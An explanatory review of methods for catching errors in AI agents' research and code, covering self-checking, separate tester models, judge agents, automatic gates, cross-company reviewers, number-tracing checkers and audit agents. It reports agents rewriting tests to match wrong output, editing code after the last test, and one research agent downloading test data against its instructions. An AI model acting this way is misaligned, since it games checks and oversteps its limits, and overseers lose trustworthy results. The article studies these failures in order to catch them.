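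Authors can usually separate correct flags from false ones fastest, because they know the work, and they benefit most from finding an error before publication. When an AI agent does the work, a reviewer can flag errors in the code even earlier, before there is a paper. Google offered PAT only to authors when it tested the tool on more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences. Over 90% of survey respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual. At the two conferences, 12% and 35% of respondents said it had identified a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

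When authors decide which AI comments to act on, the results they hope for can influence which errors get corrected, even if the AI checks every paper equally. An author with 50 comments on a draft may investigate those that could improve a disappointing result and dismiss those that could undermine a welcome one. A journal could reduce this bias by asking authors to submit all the comments with a short answer to each, and having someone else check a random sample of the ones they dismissed.

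## Checks built into the work of AI agents and how much they catch

When an AI agent does an analysis, checks can run before later steps depend on a mistake, rather than only once the paper is finished. To measure how missed mistakes affect later work, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 software requests, in which each request built on the agent's own earlier code. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

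The weakest checks rely on the agent's own judgement or on another model's reading of the finished code, while stronger ones compare the work with something neither model wrote. Most measurements come from software and simulation tasks that differ in difficulty, so small differences between the rates mean little.

### Agents that check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. AI judges marked the point in the log of each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the files as they stood at that point and ran the task's official tests on them, so that they could compare the agent's verdict on its solution with the test results.

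The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. When they reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. But only 52% of the solutions they passed were correct.

A pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct because most first solutions were wrong. The averages are consistent with about 31 of every 100 being right. The agents would then pass 28 of those 31 and 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so only about half of the passed solutions would be right. If 80 of every 100 had been right, the same detection rates would give 72 correct passes and 8 wrong ones, making a pass right 90% of the time. An agent's approval of its own work is therefore least informative on the tasks it most often gets wrong.

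Agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% to 76% across models. Detection and repair together fixed about 30% of the wrong first solutions. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25 percentage points from the first solution to the final one, so self-checking is well worth doing.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked at why agents miss their own errors. Their 17 tasks involved finite-element analysis, which calculates how an object deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems, for a total of 1,020 runs. In 249 runs, the agent submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. Three AI judges classified the faults in the agents' checks, with more than one fault possible per submission, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which they disagreed.

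| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tested too few situations | 73.1% | It tried only a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape |
| Agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | It took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole method was right |
| Expected answer shared the code's mistake | 28.5% | Code and test both misread the same material parameter |
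| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | The untested version produced an impossible negative strain |
| Test allowed too large an error | 4.4% | An answer of zero would have passed |

These percentages are shares of failed submissions, so they do not measure how often agents adjust tests overall. The 12% is 30 runs, or about 3% of all 1,020, but agents may also have adjusted tests in runs that succeeded.

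A mistake shared by the code and its tests is especially hard for an agent to find alone, for the same reason that two programs by one model can agree and both be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues therefore gave the coding and testing to different models. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote its own tests and kept them for every later version, and only the tester could approve the submission. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves, which made it harder to write code just to pass them.

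When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and runs cost 77 cents on average. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 5, the most consistent single agent, at 87 cents per run. Part of the difference may come from the models, because Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable as single agents that could execute code.

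The model that writes the best code does not necessarily write the best tests. When the models had to write code without running it, Fable did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. But only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. Even so, the pair did about as well when they swapped the roles of coder and tester, with 75 of 85 submissions correct.

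### A second model reading finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether one model can judge another's finished code. Each of ten models reviewed 2,180 programs, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The Claude and GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct programs.

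The test was hard because an agent had submitted each wrong program as finished, so it had probably already fixed the obvious mistakes. Each wrong program also had a correct counterpart by the same model for the same request, so a reviewer could not rely on a general impression of quality. The programs were ordinary changes to Python projects, not data analyses. The result is good evidence that models struggle to find mistakes that another capable model has missed, but it does not show that they would overlook a swapped label in a short script.

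Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a reliable outside check would help. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of chains that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. However, the extra repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

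False alarms did little harm in this setting. When the researchers told two of the agents that correct work had failed, it still passed the tests after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points. An agent can therefore handle many more false alarms than a scientist who has to respond to each one personally.

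### Tests that do not need the right answer

Cuadron and Gupta could use hidden tests written by the projects' developers. A new analysis has no such tests, but metamorphic tests and synthetic data can partly replace them. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes agents that analyse data from IXPE, an X-ray telescope, and write the tools they need. The instructions for a new tool call for metamorphic tests, which check that splitting or combining the input leaves the result unchanged. They can also call for a test of whether the tool recovers a known signal from synthetic data. A different agent makes those data in advance, so that the agent writing the tool does not also choose the signal it should recover.

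IXPE has three detectors that measure the polarisation of X-rays, which is how strongly they vibrate in one preferred direction and the angle of that direction. One human-written routine in Zhou's toolkit contained two silent errors. It left out the third detector, and it added uncertainties instead of variances (squared uncertainties). A person noticed the errors and an agent fixed them. The invented numbers below show which tests could have found them.

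Suppose each of three detectors records 10,000 X-rays in its own file, and the routine skips the third file whenever it gets three. Running the routine on each file separately gives 10,000 each time, so running it on all three together should give 30,000, but it prints 20,000.

Splitting one detector's file in half tests the uncertainties. The uncertainty of a count is its square root, so the whole file, with 10,000 counts, has an uncertainty of 100, and each half, with 5,000, has an uncertainty of 70.7. Adding the variances of the halves and taking the square root gives √(70.7² + 70.7²) = 100, the same as for the whole file. Adding the uncertainties instead gives 141.

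To test the routine with a planted signal, another agent simulates a source with 10% polarisation at an angle of 30 degrees. If the routine omits the third detector, it still returns about 10% and 30 degrees, because the other two measure the same source, and the error bars are only 1.22 times as wide as they should be. The planted signal is better at exposing an error that reverses the angle.

| Silent error | Split or combine the input | Recover the planted signal |
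|---|---|---|
| Code leaves out the third detector | Fails: 20,000 instead of 30,000 | Probably passes |
| Code adds uncertainties instead of variances | Fails: 141 instead of 100 | Passes unless it also checks the error bars |
| Code reverses the sign of the angle | Passes: both halves have the same wrong sign | Fails: −30° instead of 30° |
| Simulation and analysis use the same wrong definition of the angle | Passes | Passes |

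Shuffling the order of the X-rays should not change their total polarisation, but it would change a result that depends on timing, so the tester has to know which changes should not affect the result being tested.

Simulations also have to obey physical laws. A conservation check tests, for example, whether the amount of water in a model of a closed tank stays the same. A convergence check repeats the calculation on finer and finer grids. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. If three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, give 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05, the answer changes by 0.60 and then by 0.15, which is the expected ratio of 4. A ratio of 2 would suggest a coding error, such as a badly handled boundary.

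A test of this kind found an error in one of Hamdi and colleagues' runs with a separate tester. Fable had written code that matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, the tester, then moved every point on the object's boundary by the same distance, which should move every interior point by that distance too. One point ended up in the wrong place, and Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative. The final version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

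A failed test of this kind is strong evidence of a bug, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the code is right. In the finite-element study, 70% of the failed submissions had relied on general properties. A program that solves the wrong equation can still conserve water and converge. In the drug trial with the swapped arms, total admissions are 100 with either labelling, so a check on that total would pass.

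### Automatic judges and lists of known bugs

Checking a simulation in this way normally takes an expert. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, used an AI judge agent instead. Before any code runs, the agent checks the units, the boundary conditions, and whether the problem has a single stable solution. After the run, it checks the results against conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits.

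Without the judge, 56 of 134 simulations (42%) gave a wrong answer with no warning. The checks before the run reduced this to 8 (6%), and the checks afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5%). Both remaining errors occurred at bifurcation points, where a tiny difference determines which of several solutions a system follows, such as which way a column buckles. The judge took an average of 12% of the total running time.

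The 134 cases include 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks and 50 inputs intended to provoke failures. The other 72 tasks are better evidence, because 12 outside scientists supplied them and an independent coordinator collected them before the runs. With the judge, the system answered 64 correctly and one incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other seven, three of which were unsolvable as stated. Without the judge, it was wrong on 47% of the tasks. The judge raised a quality warning on six of the correct answers.

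These results are impressive, but Yang, the only author, works for the company developing the system, as the paper discloses. Outside researchers have repeated only the 12 design problems. The judge's error bounds also assume that the system is solving the right problem. A language model translates the scientist's request into equations, and it wrote incorrect equations for 4 of 20 deliberately difficult requests. Yang writes in one place that the judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%.

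A linter, a program that scans code for known kinds of mistakes, costs less to run. In *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), a small language model on the researcher's own computer answers 66 prepared questions about each file. One question is whether the code used test data to calculate the averages for rescaling the training data, a form of data leakage.

| Material | Bugs found | Alarms that were right |
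|---|---|---|
| Notebooks labelled by people: rescaling mistake | 100% | 65% |
| Notebooks labelled by people: repeated use of the same test data | 18% | 80% |
| 148 bugs planted by Claude in 50 files | 85% | 58% |
| Code from published papers, not used to refine the questions | Unknown | 54% |

Samsonau's tool found no cases in which the same rows appeared in both the training and the test data. Claude, not a person, judged whether the alarms on the published code were right. In another set of papers, only 5 of the 21 alarms labelled critical were right. Still, a scan takes 1 to 2.5 minutes per file, so the tool is a quick first check if an agent sorts the alarms. It would not find the swapped arms in the drug trial, because the code alone does not show which number stands for the drug.

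### An automatic gate and a reviewer from another company

In Zhou's system, a new tool has to pass two checks before the agents can use it. An automatic "gate" runs the tool's tests twice, checks that the required files are present, and looks for signs of invented data. A model from a different company than the tool's author then reads the code, the instructions and the gate's report. A person decides later whether to move the tool into the trusted collection.

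To measure the catch rate, Zhou planted 65 defects, one at a time, in copies of the toolkit. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Planted defect | Number | Gate stopped | Reviewer stopped | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | – | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
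| Hidden limit, such as an arbitrary fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects that exploit the gate's weaknesses | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The gate let through 47 defects, including all 15 wrong results that the tests missed, which are most like silent errors in real research. The reviewer stopped 46 of the 47. When Zhou switched off either of two parts of the gate, the reviewer caught every defect that part had stopped. Without the reviewer, 46 defects got through. The gate probably helps mainly by saving the reviewer some work.

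Eleven of the 15 wrong results came from objections the reviewer had raised in earlier analyses, so it was already known to find errors of that kind. Excluding those 11, the reviewer still stopped 35 of 36.

The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. It criticised the tests as inadequate in all 40 cases, and Zhou found that most of these objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence that a result is wrong. At these rates, if 10 of 100 new tools contained a serious defect, the reviewer would reject nearly all of those 10 and about 52 of the other 90.

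GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the strict reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where it was barely better than chance. The two results are easier to compare if we subtract the share of good code rejected from the share of bad code rejected, so that a reviewer who guesses scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98 − 58 = 40 percentage points in Zhou's test, while no model in Cuadron and Gupta's study scored more than 15. The gap is most likely because planted defects are easier to see than mistakes an agent has already overlooked in its own work. The catch rate for natural errors may therefore be well below 46 out of 47.

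Zhou compared eight models as reviewers and chose the one that caught the most defects. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. Each unnecessary rejection leads to another review and uses up one of the author's five allowed submissions. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the tool, the median cost was $82 per attempt, and 3 of 10 attempts ended without an approved tool. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote it, all five attempts succeeded at a median cost of $6.50, though DeepSeek may have made simpler changes.

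In one complete analysis, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool. The agents then reported only 8 of the 14 quantities they were supposed to measure and listed the other six as missing, which is better than a silent error but leaves the research unfinished.

Zhou used a reviewer from another company because models tend to favour their own output and may share blind spots. That is sensible, but the experiment did not measure the benefit. Zhou had planted the defects, so there was no AI author whose blind spots a reviewer from the same company might share.

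### Tracing a reported number to its source

An agent can use a correct tool and still copy the wrong number into its report. Zhou's system allows a number in a report only if it appears in the research request or in the saved output of an approved tool, or if the agent states where it appears in a cited paper. In one run, an agent calculated two missing values with its own code, outside the toolkit, and the final report listed both as not measured.

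Zhou acknowledges a gap in the rule. The software confirms that the number appears somewhere in the tool's output, but not that it is the right number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this gap using the papers and files that AI agents produced for *Into the Unknown*. When they searched an agent's result files for a reported number, the search accepted 87 to 95% of the numbers that did not belong to the result described, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value matches something. Even when they slightly altered a reported number to make it certainly wrong, they found a match 88% of the time.

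Their own checker compares the words around a number as well as the number itself. It works in six steps:

1. It extracts numbers such as decimals and percentages from the paper, together with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column heading and the caption.
2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels, such as the column heading and the file name. It leaves out code and notes, because a number there does not show that an experiment produced it.
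3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number and sets aside those from large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words match. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set of words in the entry's label, the score is |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|). With nine words in C, four in E and three in both, there are ten different words in all, and the score is 3/√90 = 0.32.
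5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593.
6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

In one paper, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a match score of 0.38, and certified the claim. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one version of a method. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. The people who labelled the claims agreed with both decisions.

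Of 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the result that the paper described. But the checker certified only 23% of all the numbers, and in the final test sample, people could trace 19 of the 31 that it had not certified. Treating uncertified numbers as errors would therefore be wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, compared with seven for the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. The checker uses no language model, so rerunning it costs almost nothing. However, it exceeded its time limit of 20 to 40 minutes on 15 of the 135 submissions because their result files were very large.

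A number can be wrong even when its source is known. In the drug trial, the script with the swapped arms would save −10 under the label "difference, drug minus usual care", and the checker could certify it. When Zhou's agents repeated a published study of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all 14 of their measurements agreed with the published values within three standard deviations, but the ten that measured polarisation strength were all too low. The agents reported this pattern but did not find its cause. Zhou and co-authors traced it in a related paper to the way the analysis weighted individual X-rays.

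### Agents that audit the whole record

An audit agent reads the trace of another agent's research and answers questions about it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step, so an auditor can return to any point and rerun the work.

In a test published in November 2026, researchers took 50 claims from an AI system's research on variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. It was graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were right. With the report and the trace of the system's work, the auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims, so it must have missed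 most of the alterations.

How well auditors did also depended on how the trace was organised. They did worse with the records of two other systems because the evidence was harder to find. In one case, someone had removed a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the removal because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

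Queen and colleagues also gave eight people up to an hour to look for planted errors in an AI-written paper. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

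The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of the audit agent from the benefit of the saved record. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, so the group without the logs would have had no fair chance of finding them. The 19 reports that matched no planted error are not necessarily false alarms, because the paper may also have contained unplanted errors. In at least one case the audit agent raised a false alarm, which it withdrew when a participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

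Both tests used errors in the written claims, so they show that an auditor can find a report that contradicts its own record. A silent error in the code would usually leave the report and the record in agreement. Audit agents can sometimes find those errors too. Queen and colleagues' research system downloaded the test data against its instructions while working on predicting the effects of protein mutations. An audit agent traced the suspicious predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to the end of the fifth round, blocked access to the data and reran the later rounds.
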